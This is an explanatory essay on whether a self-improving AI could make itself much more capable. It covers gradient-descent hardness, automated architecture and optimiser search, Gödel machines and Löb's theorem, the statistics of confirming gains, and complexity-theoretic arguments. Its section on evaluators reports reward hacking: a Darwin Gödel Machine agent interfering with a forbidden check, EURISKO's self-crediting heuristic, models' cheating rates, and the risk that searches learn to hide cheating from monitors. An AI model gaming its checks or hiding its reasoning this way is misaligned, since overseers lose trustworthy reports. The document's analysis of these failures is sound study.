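Parity is the standard example of a problem on which gradient descent fails. The task is to say whether a string of d binary digits has an odd or even number of ones in a secret set of positions. Any two different sets of positions give the same answer on exactly half of all strings, so a guess that gets 29 of 30 positions right scores no better than a coin toss, and gradient descent has no gradual improvement to follow.

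Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) proved in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* that, for any architecture, the variance of a network's gradient across all possible secret sets is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G depends on the network but not on the secret. At d = 30, 2ᵈ is about a billion, so the gradient is almost the same whatever the secret is. In their experiment, a network large enough to compute the answer did no better than guessing at around 30 digits.

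An ordinary algorithm, Gaussian elimination, finds the secret set of digits from a number of examples roughly proportional to the total number of digits. Older theory showed only that some parity must be hard for any given method. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that gradient descent with added noise fails on each parity, including the one that uses every digit, if the network has a single hidden layer and standard random starting weights. The number of steps gradient descent needs grows exponentially with the number of digits that matter.

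Training can be slow even without bad local minima. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) analysed tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network that can compute parity. They proved that if such a network can represent the target exactly, every local minimum is global, provided that the weights are as small as they can be for the function they compute. Yet parity remains hard for these networks. At one natural halfway point, a change of size r in the weights can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1), where n is the number of digits. With 32 digits and a change of 0.1, that is 10⁻¹⁷ times the constant. A path down exists, but it is so flat that a search could take exponentially long to follow it. So even a proof that a landscape has no bad local optima would not guarantee that a seed AI could cross it in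 reasonable time.

Extra information can make the problem easy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several images, each showing a sloping line, and asked for the parity of the number that sloped upwards. With labels only for the final answer, training made no visible progress once there were enough images, even after 20,000 steps. When the individual images were labelled too, 2,500 steps were enough. The rewards for simpler functions in Avida helped in the same way. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can also learn parity if it starts from carefully constructed weights. Shoshani and Shamir describe such constructions as making the network carry out a general-purpose computation such as Gaussian elimination, so someone has to know the algorithm already.

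Parity is a poor guide to everyday training because most practical tasks give partial credit. Two other kinds of stall are more common. One is loss of plasticity, in which a network that keeps training on new material becomes worse at learning. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues described networks that learned thousands of image-recognition tasks in succession. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a much simpler linear model achieves. Continually resetting a few little-used neurons largely prevented the decline. A seed AI that kept retraining the same weights would have to counter this loss or periodically retrain from scratch.

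The other occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its own actions. It can't learn from a reward it never receives. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN network outplayed people at many Atari games but scored zero at *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. Language models can get stuck in the same way. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts and training samples 16 attempts at a time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 81%. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%, and when all 16 fail, methods that compare the attempts with one another have no gradient to follow.

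### Low loss and efficient algorithms

A network can also reach a low loss without finding an efficient algorithm. A clear example is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in 2023. They had trained it to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7, using 30% of all possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs, making almost no errors on them and very many on the rest. After thousands more passes through the data, it began to get the other pairs right too.

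By then it had learned a general method. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, combines the angles using trigonometric identities, and gives every possible answer c a score close to

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k runs over a handful of whole numbers. Each cosine is largest when c is the correct answer, and adding several makes that answer stand out. A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total were 113 or more. The network uses over 200,000 weights to do the same thing.

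The memorised table and the trigonometric method both give almost no error on the training pairs, so the error alone could not determine which one the network learned. Training also penalised large weights, which seems to have pushed the network towards the more general trigonometric method. Neither the error nor the penalty measures computing time. A standard network does the same number of multiplications whatever its weights are, so changing them can't make a single pass faster, although it can make a language model write less before it answers.

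Trained networks contain a lot of waste. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues removed about 89% of the weights of AlexNet, an image classifier, and retrained the rest without losing accuracy. Choromanska and colleagues allowed each weight only three values and lost less than 2.5% in accuracy on a digit-recognition task. Distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one, also works well. DistilBERT, a language model from 2019, is 40% smaller and 60% faster than the model it imitates and keeps 97% of its measured performance.

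Training a small network from the start is often harder than training a large one and then shrinking it. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the 17-neuron solution always existed, but few runs found it without spare neurons. Similarly, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin reported in 2018 that some subnetworks with 10 to 20% of the original weights could learn as well as the full network, but only if they started from the same values they had in the original; they did worse with new random values. People could identify these subnetworks only after training the whole network. Wasteful designs can therefore be a practical route to efficient ones, and a seed AI could train a large network and then shrink it.

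### Automated search for architectures and optimisers

Weights have gradients because they are continuous numbers and the loss changes smoothly with them. The choice of architecture, training method or next experiment has no such gradient. Some methods blend layer types from a fixed list written by people, so that gradient descent can choose among them. Otherwise, testing a design means training a network. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) describes a small automated loop of such tests by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a language model edits a training script, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the score improves. That allows at most 288 tests a day, and each test gives a single score instead of a slope for each of a billion weights.

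In 2016, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used 800 graphics processors to train 12,800 candidate architectures, and the best matched the leading human designs on a small image benchmark. Three years later, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that random search did about as well as several more elaborate methods. Much of the success came from the people who defined the search space, because they had left out most of the bad designs.

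Language models can now search without such a menu. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) starts with no architecture and writes complete ones. Its best designs had error rates of 2.05% on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and 15.09% on the harder CIFAR-100, lower than those of all the earlier automated searches in the comparison. The system in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 18.91% to 94.11%. Guessing gives 10% and human designs passed 94% about a decade ago, so this gain is less impressive than it sounds, although the system was looking for small networks.

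Guiding a search matters more when most designs are bad. *AutoMem* (2026) describes a search for ways to give an AI agent a memory. Of ten designs picked at random, most scored below the 65.0 that the agent got with no memory, and the best scored 69.7. The guided search found stronger designs with roughly half as much searching. Testing on fewer tasks did not make random search effective, because the design that won on a small batch scored only 63.0 on the full set.

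The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights, so a better one would speed up all later training. The usual choice is Adam, which people designed and which tracks two running averages for every weight. In 2023, Xiangning Chen and colleagues used an automated search over short programs to find Lion, which needs only one. It mixes the current gradient g with a running average m and uses only the sign of the result:

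w ← w − η[sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) + λw],

where β₁ sets the mixture and λ slowly shrinks the weights. People can read and analyse a rule this short. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns, however, that a rule discovered on small models may not work as well in full-scale training.

Other searches have had mixed results. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports evolved rules that beat Adam on image tasks, but in *CliffSearch* (2026) one search procedure ranked Adam, its starting point, above everything it discovered. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) looked at the 28 highest-scoring language models in late 2025 and found that every developer that disclosed its optimiser had used a version of Adam or Muon, both designed by humans rather than found by automated search.

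### Why a system would not edit its own weights by hand

A self-improving network could in principle rewrite its weights directly, as a programmer rewrites code, instead of training. The main argument against this is that weights are more like compiled code than source code. One weight usually contributes to many abilities, so choosing which way to move it requires the information that a gradient provides. The network would have to calculate the gradient or predict it, and predicting it accurately for billions of weights is unlikely to require less computation.

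Some direct edits to a network's weights work. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed single facts in a language model, such as the city where a landmark stands, by calculating a small adjustment to one layer. But later researchers found that such edits damage a model as they accumulate. Averaging the weights of two networks can also work if they shared the early part of their training, because the loss then often stays low along the straight line between them. A system that understood its own circuits much better than people now do might manage larger edits, much as AI learned to predict how proteins fold, and the argument does not rule this out.

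For now, writing training examples and using gradient descent to change the weights takes fewer resources than the alternative. The system must still choose the examples, and it usually has to train on them to find out how good they are.

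## How a self-improver decides that a change is an improvement

A self-improving system must decide whether to keep each change it makes to itself. It can try to prove that the change helps, or it can run the new version and compare its score with the old version's. A proof can be conclusive, but only for changes simple enough to reason about exactly. Tests work on almost any change, but a lucky score or a flawed test can make a bad change look good.

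### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He preferred proof to testing because, if a program's task is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime, fully testing one new version would take that whole lifetime. Checking a finished proof takes very little time.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which can be any existing learning program, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. Its code also contains axioms. These describe the hardware, the starting code itself, whatever its makers know about the environment, and the utility function, which is normally the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. Improvement then works like this:

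1. The proof searcher runs many short programs. Each one writes a candidate rewrite and tries to build a proof about it.
2. These programs can extend a proof only with an axiom, a recorded observation or a valid inference, so they can't slip in a false step.
3. The searcher looks for one kind of theorem, which states that utility will be higher if the machine runs the rewrite at a certain time t than if it carries on as it is.
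4. If it finds such a theorem before time t, the machine runs the rewrite at t. The rewrite may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

The proof doesn't have to give exact utilities. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher and installing it takes a negligible share of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile.

Schmidhuber claims that every rewrite the machine accepts is globally optimal, with no local maxima. He argues that "carrying on as it is" includes continuing to search, and so includes every better rewrite the searcher might find later. A proof that switching now is better therefore covers all those alternatives.

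This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It compares the rewrite only with what this searcher would find in the time left, according to its axioms. If a far better design exists but the searcher would need a million years to find it, the machine can correctly accept a modest improvement today. The guarantee also covers only the rewrites the machine accepts. In the landscape of ten designs, a Gödel machine at design 3 could jump straight to design 9 if it could prove that the jump would be an improvement. Otherwise it would stay at design 3 forever, which the theorem allows.

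### Why nobody has built a full version

The starting searcher divides its time among short programs according to their length. If it can choose from 16 instructions at each position, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 1 in 16²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴. If that program would find the proof in a million steps, a searcher running a billion steps a second would need nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe to find it. The machine could speed up its own searcher, but only after finding a first useful proof.

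A better theorem prover would shorten the search, but the machine would still need suitable axioms. To prove that a change will help a coding agent, it would need an exact description of the agent's language model and of the tasks users will bring. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, say that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. They point out that even a tool for running tests, which seems sure to help, may suit one agent and confuse another. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* likewise describes a feasible Gödel machine as out of reach until language-model agents arrived. The systems built on those agents mostly do without the proofs.

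Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies, as Schmidhuber accepts, that some real improvements can't be proved from the machine's axioms. The machine doesn't adopt these, and he adds that people couldn't prove them either. But people can adopt a change without proof, and they have made most improvements to software that way.

### Trusting a successor

Another difficulty arises when the new version will also make decisions by proof. Suppose a machine reasons in a formal system T, and its successor will also use T, making any change it can prove safe. The machine can't list those future changes in advance, but it could approve the successor if it could prove that every change T proves safe is in fact safe.

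Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, prevents this. For any statement P, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P. If T could prove that implication for every P, it could prove it for 0 = 1, and so could prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the resulting problem for self-improving programs the Löbian obstacle.

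The machine could check each of the successor's changes itself, but then the successor would add little. It could instead give the successor a weaker system that T can prove sound, but the next successor would need a still weaker one. Schmidhuber argues that a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. The theorem would have to establish this, but Löb's result rules out the most natural way of proving it.

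Many useful changes avoid the obstacle. For example, the machine can prove, without assuming anything about T's reliability, that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in less time. A designer may also accept evidence from experience instead of proof, as a tester does. In Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence*, the first intelligent beings notice that the usual axioms of arithmetic have never produced a contradiction, conclude that they probably never will, and build them into their AI.

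### What it costs to confirm a small gain

Suppose the old version of a program solves 50% of tasks and the new one solves 51%. To tell them apart, a system needs enough trials for the difference to stand out from luck. By the usual standard, it accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of trials needed for each version is then about

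n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. For 50% and 51%, this gives about 39,000 trials per version. The next table also shows how long the trials would take with 100 copies of each version running at once.

| New success rate (old rate 50%) | Trials per version | One-minute tasks | Eight-hour tasks |
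|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 385 | 4 minutes | 31 hours |
| 55% | 1,560 | 16 minutes | 5 days |
| 52% | 9,800 | 1.6 hours | 33 days |
| 51% | 39,000 | 6.5 hours | 131 days |

Halving the size of a gain quadruples the number of trials needed to confirm it. This matters because small gains compound. A hundred successive gains of 1% would multiply performance by 2.7. As a program improves and the large gains run out, it has to run more trials to confirm each gain that remains.

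The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how few trials a system may be able to run on each new version. Zhang and colleagues tested each new agent on 10 software tasks, added another 50 if it could still edit code, and brought the total to 200 only for the top candidates. With 200 independent trials per version, a system can reliably detect a difference of about 14 percentage points. That is enough to confirm the rise in score from 20% to 50% over the whole run, but not most of the individual steps.

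Luck matters more when a self-improver picks the best of many candidates. If 100 equally good versions each attempt 200 tasks and solve half of them on average, the top scorer will typically score about 9 points above its true ability. Retesting it on new tasks removes this bias but takes more computation. A short test can also miss rare faults. If a change causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks, a 200-task test has only a 2% chance of revealing it. Yampolskiy worries that such errors would accumulate over many generations until they affected the system's judgement of its own successors.

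A self-improver can reduce the number of trials it needs. One way is to give both versions the same tasks, because only the tasks on which they differ count. If they differ on one task in ten, 7,800 tasks are enough to detect a one-point gain. A system can also test ten changes together. If each adds a point, confirming the total takes about 385 trials, although the test could miss a harmful change among the good ones. Speed is much easier to measure than success. If a program's running time varies by about 1% from run to run, 16 runs of each version are enough to detect a 1% improvement. A self-improver can therefore check a faster routine in few runs, as long as it can verify that the outputs are still correct.

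A system doesn't always need to confirm that each change is an improvement. Gradient descent makes millions of small changes to a network without testing each one, because changes that follow the gradient help on average. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, adopted a new network only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best. A network that was no better would pass this test about 2% of the time. The next version, AlphaZero, kept improving without the test. A search can tolerate some bad changes if most of its proposals are good, but it depends heavily on its tests if most are harmful.

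Long tasks are slow to run and yield little information, since a week of work may end in a single pass or fail. Someone also has to supply thousands of different week-long tasks with reliable marking. Self-improvement is the longest task of all. To find out whether a change makes a system better at improving itself, the system has to run the whole process with and without the change. Suppose the final scores of such runs typically vary by 5 points and the change adds 2. Confirming the gain would take about 98 runs of each version. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run took two weeks and cost $22,000. At that rate, testing each version would cost more than $2 million and take nearly four years if the runs took place one after another.

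In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and his colleagues tried to judge such long-term effects without separate runs. Their success-story algorithm let a program modify itself as it worked. From time to time, the algorithm checked whether the program had earned reward faster since each change than before it, and undid the changes that failed this test. This check accounts for how one change prepares the way for later ones. But with only one history, it is hard to tell whether a change helped or the environment became easier.

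### How a search exploits its evaluator

More trials reduce the effect of luck, but they don't help if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. A search keeps whatever scores well, so if a trick raises the score more easily than real improvement does, the search will tend to find the trick. This is usually called reward hacking, which the US standards agency NIST describes as converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. A self-improving program could therefore keep raising its score without becoming more efficient.

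In the early 1980s, EURISKO gave every concept a numerical rating of its worth. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, each concept also had a slot for the name of its creator. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible rating. It had found nothing useful, but whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, it added its own name as a creator. EURISKO then used it more often. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg compare heuristics like this to viruses.

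EURISKO's heuristics could change its code, including any safeguard Lenat added, so he eventually prevented them from modifying a small part of the program. This limits self-improvement, since a program that can't modify its evaluator can't improve it. The Gödel machine, by contrast, can change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is good according to the old one, so it can't simply give itself a higher score. This protects the utility function from tampering, but it doesn't correct one that was badly chosen at the start.

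Zhang and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its language model, which sometimes reported using a tool when it hadn't. They scored each agent from 0 to 2 on three tasks and ran the system for 150 iterations. One agent scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another scored 2 after only two changes by interfering with the check, which its instructions forbade. A search that kept only the top scorer would have chosen the second agent. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found such gaming more common when they left it visible.

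Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes 25 scenarios that measure cheating by AI agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. The rates depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, at 11%, and that the next best model cheated 39% of the time.

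Even the lowest of these rates could be a serious problem for a long search. Suppose one proposed change in 1,000 is a real improvement, and the agent cheats successfully on 0.8% of its proposals. For every 1,000 proposals, one real improvement and eight fakes would pass the test, so eight out of nine accepted changes would be worthless. The true proportion could be much lower, because ordinary proposals may offer fewer chances to cheat than scenarios designed to measure cheating. But the cheating rate still has to be low compared with the rate of real improvements, which falls as improvements become harder to find.

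A separate monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could catch many cases of reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a study by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward hacking episodes came with a written rationale. But using the monitor's verdict as part of the score is risky, because the search may then favour agents that cheat without writing it down.

### How much a closed program can gain

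Another argument against self-improvement is that a program cannot output a program of greater algorithmic complexity than its own. The algorithmic complexity (or Kolmogorov complexity) of a program or any other string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The data-compression researcher Matt Mahoney made this argument in *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), where he asked for a working model of recursive self-improvement and gave other reasons to doubt that one was possible.

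Mahoney later turned this into a limit on self-improvement, which Yampolskiy takes to imply that little gain in knowledge is possible in practice. The limit is easy to derive. Take a program P with no random numbers and no input from outside, and let Pₙ be what it has become after n steps. Anyone can reproduce Pₙ from three things: the original program, the instruction "run this for n steps and print the result", and the number n. The instruction has a fixed length, and writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits. So, apart from a few extra bits to mark where n ends,

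K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P) + log₂ n + c,

where K is algorithmic complexity and c is a constant. The same reasoning works if n counts generations instead of steps. After 10¹⁸ steps, the program has gained at most about 60 bits, less than it takes to store this word: "algorithm".

The derivation is correct, but algorithmic complexity doesn't measure speed or skill. A string of random digits has the highest complexity for its length and can't do anything, while an efficient algorithm can be very short. Bubble sort, a simple sorting method, needs up to about 500 billion comparisons to put a million items in order. Merge sort needs about 20 million, and its code is only a few lines longer. A program that replaced bubble sort with merge sort would make up to 25,000 times fewer comparisons, but its complexity would hardly change.

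Mahoney also argued that an agent able to produce a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. This is true in the sense that, with unlimited time, the first agent could build the second and copy its answers. But *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* points out that although a machine may be able to simulate everything it could build, what it builds can run much faster than the simulation. The purpose of a seed AI is to gain that speed by improving itself.

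Self-play in games shows how much ability can grow in this way. In 2017, AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random weights, and learned only from games against itself. Within a day it was playing better than Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time. It did this by working out the consequences of rules it already had. Its millions of final weights have small algorithmic complexity, because anyone with the training code, the starting value for its random-number generator and the number of steps could in principle reproduce them.

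Chess suits this method because the rules determine who has won, and the opponent improves along with the player. Mahoney considered chess as a model of self-improvement but objected that progress would end once the agents had solved the game. That limit applies to chess, not to closed programs in general. Algorithm design leaves far more room for improvement, but a program needs some other way to decide which algorithm is better.

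### What outside data and proof checkers add

Mahoney's bound does matter for facts that don't follow from what a program already has. A closed program can't work out what a particular user wants or how a new material behaves just by thinking. By the formula, it would need around 2 to the power of 8 million steps to gain one megabyte of such information, whereas a program with an internet connection can download it in a second. Mahoney counted a process as recursive self-improvement only if it used no outside information that was unavailable at the start. A practical seed AI doesn't need to meet that condition. It can read, run experiments and collect results from users, which also gives it tests that it didn't write itself.

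For algorithms and mathematics, a system can get reliable judgements without outside data. Mahoney suggested using problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. He objected to his own suggestion because nobody has proved such problems to be hard, so choosing a good set would itself take intelligence. But a self-improver doesn't need that proof, because it can collect problems that its current version fails to solve in an hour and test whether a new version does better.

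A formal proof checker extends this to statements about programs. It is a fairly small program that accepts a proof only if every line follows from the rules. The system proposing the proof can be much more capable than the checker and need not be trustworthy. If that system proves that a new routine always gives the same outputs as the old one, nobody has to run 39,000 trials to check the outputs. This keeps the most useful part of the Gödel machine, and changes that are too complicated to prove anything about can still be judged by testing.

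However, the checker confirms only the statement it is given, so someone still has to state the right requirement. Suppose a sorting program is required only to produce output that is in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement and runs faster than any real sorting program. The requirement must also include the condition that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

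## Whether efficient algorithms can be found in reasonable time

A self-improving program with a reliable proof checker still has to find a better algorithm for the checker to accept. A method known since 1973 is guaranteed to find one, but it is far too slow to use. Several critics have argued that no practical method could do much better, drawing on complexity theory, the study of how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The algorithms that AI systems found in October and November 2026 provide a partial test of that view.

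### Searches that are guaranteed to succeed

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a universal search for problems whose answers are easy to check. It runs every possible program side by side and gives a program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. Whenever a program produces an answer, the search checks it, and it stops at the first correct one. If some program of length l would find and check the answer in t steps, the whole search takes at most about

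2ˡ × t

steps, although nobody has to know in advance which program that is.

The factor 2ˡ stays the same however large the problem is, so Levin's search is as fast as the best possible algorithm, up to a constant factor. But that constant is enormous for useful programs, which are usually thousands of bits long. Even if the best program runs in a millisecond, the search takes about 35 years when that program is 40 bits long, the length of five typed characters, and 38 trillion years when it is 80 bits long.

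Marcus Hutter found a way to avoid multiplying by this factor in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). His method starts from any program that gives the right answers, however slowly. One process works through all possible proofs, looking for other programs that provably give the same answers within a provable time limit. Another process calculates which of these limits is lowest for the current input, and a third runs that program. For every program p with a provable time limit t(x) on input x, the total time is at most

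5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. A factor of 5 is harmless. However, c grows roughly as 2 to the power of the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, makes it more than 10³⁰⁰ steps.

A seed AI built on either method would have the best possible growth rate in running time from the start, but it would be too slow to finish any task in practice. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with a similar search procedure and has the same problem.

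Prior knowledge can make the constant smaller. If a programming language has a sorting routine as a single 8-bit instruction, the constant for finding it is 256 instead of 2 to the power of several hundred. More generally, the constant is one divided by the share of search effort spent on the right program. For a language model that writes a suitable program once in 1,000 attempts, the constant is 1,000, however long the program is. The time needed to find an algorithm therefore depends on how well prior knowledge directs the search, and can't be judged from the algorithm's length.

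### What a head start in self-improvement is worth

Perry, whose solver stalled after two or three rounds, argued in *Cryonics* that this kind of bootstrapping is likely to bring only modest gains, because a solver can use self-improvement as one of its heuristics by working on itself for a while before it turns to the problem.

Suppose two copies of a solver run on identical machines, and one improves itself for a day. Both then get a problem that takes the improved copy a month. The other copy can spend its first day making the same improvements and then solve the problem the same way, finishing in a month and a day. The head start therefore saves one day, or about 3%.

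This limits the lead over a rival that can also improve itself, but not how capable either copy becomes. If a day of self-improvement makes the solver 1,000 times as fast, a problem that would have taken the original 30 days takes the improved copy 43 minutes. The other copy needs a day to improve itself and then the same 43 minutes, while a person or program that can't make the same improvements needs 30 days. A day can also be a large lead. If both copies doubled their ability every day, the one that started a day earlier would always be twice as capable.

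Levin's search is the extreme case of Perry's reasoning. A program that can turn into any other program falls behind the best one by at most the time it takes to find that one. How long a seed AI would take to find it remains an open question.

### Baum's argument that designing a mind is NP-hard

Eric Baum thought it would be very long. He made the case in his book *What Is Thought?* and again in his 2006 exchange with Yudkowsky, where he also questioned the idea of strong self-improvement. His argument has three steps:

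1. The hard part of achieving intelligence is crafting the software.
2. Crafting it is an NP-hard problem, at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, so it takes a great deal of computation.
3. Evolution did much of this computation. Human culture did more, as millions or billions of powerful brains made small improvements and passed them on.

If Baum is right, a seed AI would have to repeat much of that work or inherit its results. He relies on computational learning theory for the second step. He regards a mind as a compact program that exploits regularities in the world. Finding such a program has turned out to be NP-hard in the formal learning problems rich enough to be interesting. Baum presents the extension to minds as a good bet, not a proven result.

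Yudkowsky agreed that finding an optimal intelligence is NP-hard, and thought that probably no computer could do it, but he denied that finding a better intelligence than the current one is that hard. He put the number of candidates evolution had searched at 10⁴⁴, far too few to find anything as large as a human brain if failures gave no guidance. The arithmetic supports him, since 10⁴⁴ is about 2¹⁴⁶, and a blind search of that size can be expected to get about 146 bits of a design right. The human genome holds about 6 billion bits, and even the tenth that selection seems to preserve comes to 600 million.

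He added that if every form of intelligence were so hard to find, organisms would have had none until evolution found the human brain by luck. Each gain would also have taken exponentially more generations than the last, and the history of our ancestors doesn't show that pattern.

Yudkowsky also argued that Baum's third step counts against the second. He wrote that improvements don't accumulate on NP-hard problems, because adjusting one part breaks another. So if evolution and culture did accumulate small improvements, the problem they were solving was not NP-hard.

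This goes too far, because improvements often do add up on NP-hard problems. In the travelling salesman problem, a program can start from a reasonable tour and reverse any stretch of it whenever that makes the tour shorter. This usually ends within about 5% of the shortest tour, even though finding the shortest one is NP-hard. On balance, the correction helps Yudkowsky's conclusion. Because hill climbing can make good progress on an NP-hard problem, evolution's progress doesn't show that designing minds is easy in the technical sense. But for the same reason, a seed AI wouldn't necessarily stall even if designing minds is NP-hard.

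Evolution's success is also weaker evidence than it seems. As Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012, intelligent observers will find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, no matter how rarely it does so. The record of intermediate steps is less affected by this bias. Crows and octopuses, for example, became clever in lineages distant from ours, and our existence did not depend on their doing so.

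Baum's argument about computing time is stronger. A computer that tested a trillion candidates a second would need about 3 × 10²⁴ years to test 10⁴⁴. Any feasible seed AI must therefore learn far more from each trial than evolution did, whether or not the problem is NP-hard. Today's systems do this partly by starting from products of human culture, such as the code their language models were trained on.

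Yudkowsky passed on a further caveat from Justin Corwin. Evolution may have started at the bottom of the design space, where its first solutions were so inefficient that large gains were easy to find. The problem could still become NP-hard further up. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that could search well enough to reach that point would already have far surpassed evolved intelligence. That follows only if the hard region begins far above the human level, and Corwin's caveat leaves that open.

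### Good answers to problems that are hard to solve exactly

NP-hardness concerns methods that give an exact answer in every case, including the worst ones. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists ways around it, such as accepting an approximate answer, relying on typical cases being easier than the worst, and using special features of the problem. Researchers have found the exact shortest tour for a traveling salesman problem with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Blum and Rivest showed that training neural networks is NP-complete, but gradient descent trains large networks every day.

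The last small part of a solution can take most of the work. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found on 18 March 2003. By that June, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter by more than 69 units out of 855,597, or less than 0.01%. Proving that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer. A self-improving program could similarly find its best design long before anyone could prove it was the best.

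Approximation doesn't always make a problem easier. In one version of a logic problem called 3-SAT, the aim is to satisfy as many conditions on a list as possible. If each condition has exactly three alternatives, random guessing satisfies seven-eighths of them on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing even slightly more than seven-eighths is NP-hard, including for lists where every condition can be satisfied. This too is a worst-case result, and ordinary programs do much better on most lists. Nobody has shown whether designing intelligent programs is more like the travelling salesman problem, where near-perfect answers can be found quickly, or more like the hardest lists of conditions.

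In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that AI would lead to an intelligence explosion if people created it by an "extendible method", one that can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. The computer scientist Drew McDermott replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012), and in a separate report, *Theorem (informal statement)* (2012), he used complexity theory to argue formally that no extendible methods exist unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ.

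Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected to McDermott's definition of an extendible method, which requires each improved program to solve, in polynomial time, every problem up to some growing size in an NP-complete class. An intelligence explosion in Chalmers's sense requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms people. People can't solve NP-complete problems quickly either, so a program could far surpass them without doing so. McDermott accepted this rebuttal, but it did not address his other doubt, whether any known method can be extended far enough.

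### A model in which self-improvement is fast

Complexity theory can also be used to argue for fast self-improvement. *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency* (Wang, 2018) defines a simple model in which self-improvement is fast. The model has a finite set of programs, each of which generates other programs with fixed probabilities. The system runs its current program and switches to the newly generated one if that has a lower score. A program's score is the expected number of steps from it to the best program.

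Wang's example has four programs, and program 1 is the best:

| Program | What it generates | Expected steps to program 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly itself | 0 |
| 2 | Program 1 (75%), program 3 (25%) | 1.33 |
| 3 | Each of the four programs equally often | 2.67 |
| 4 | Program 2 (58%), itself (42%) | 3.06 |

Program 3 generates program 1 a quarter of the time, so on its own it would take four steps on average. It takes fewer because it can also switch to program 2, which is better at finding program 1. Program 4 never generates program 1 and has to go through program 2. This is a small example of recursive self-improvement, since the system keeps a program for its ability to produce good successors.

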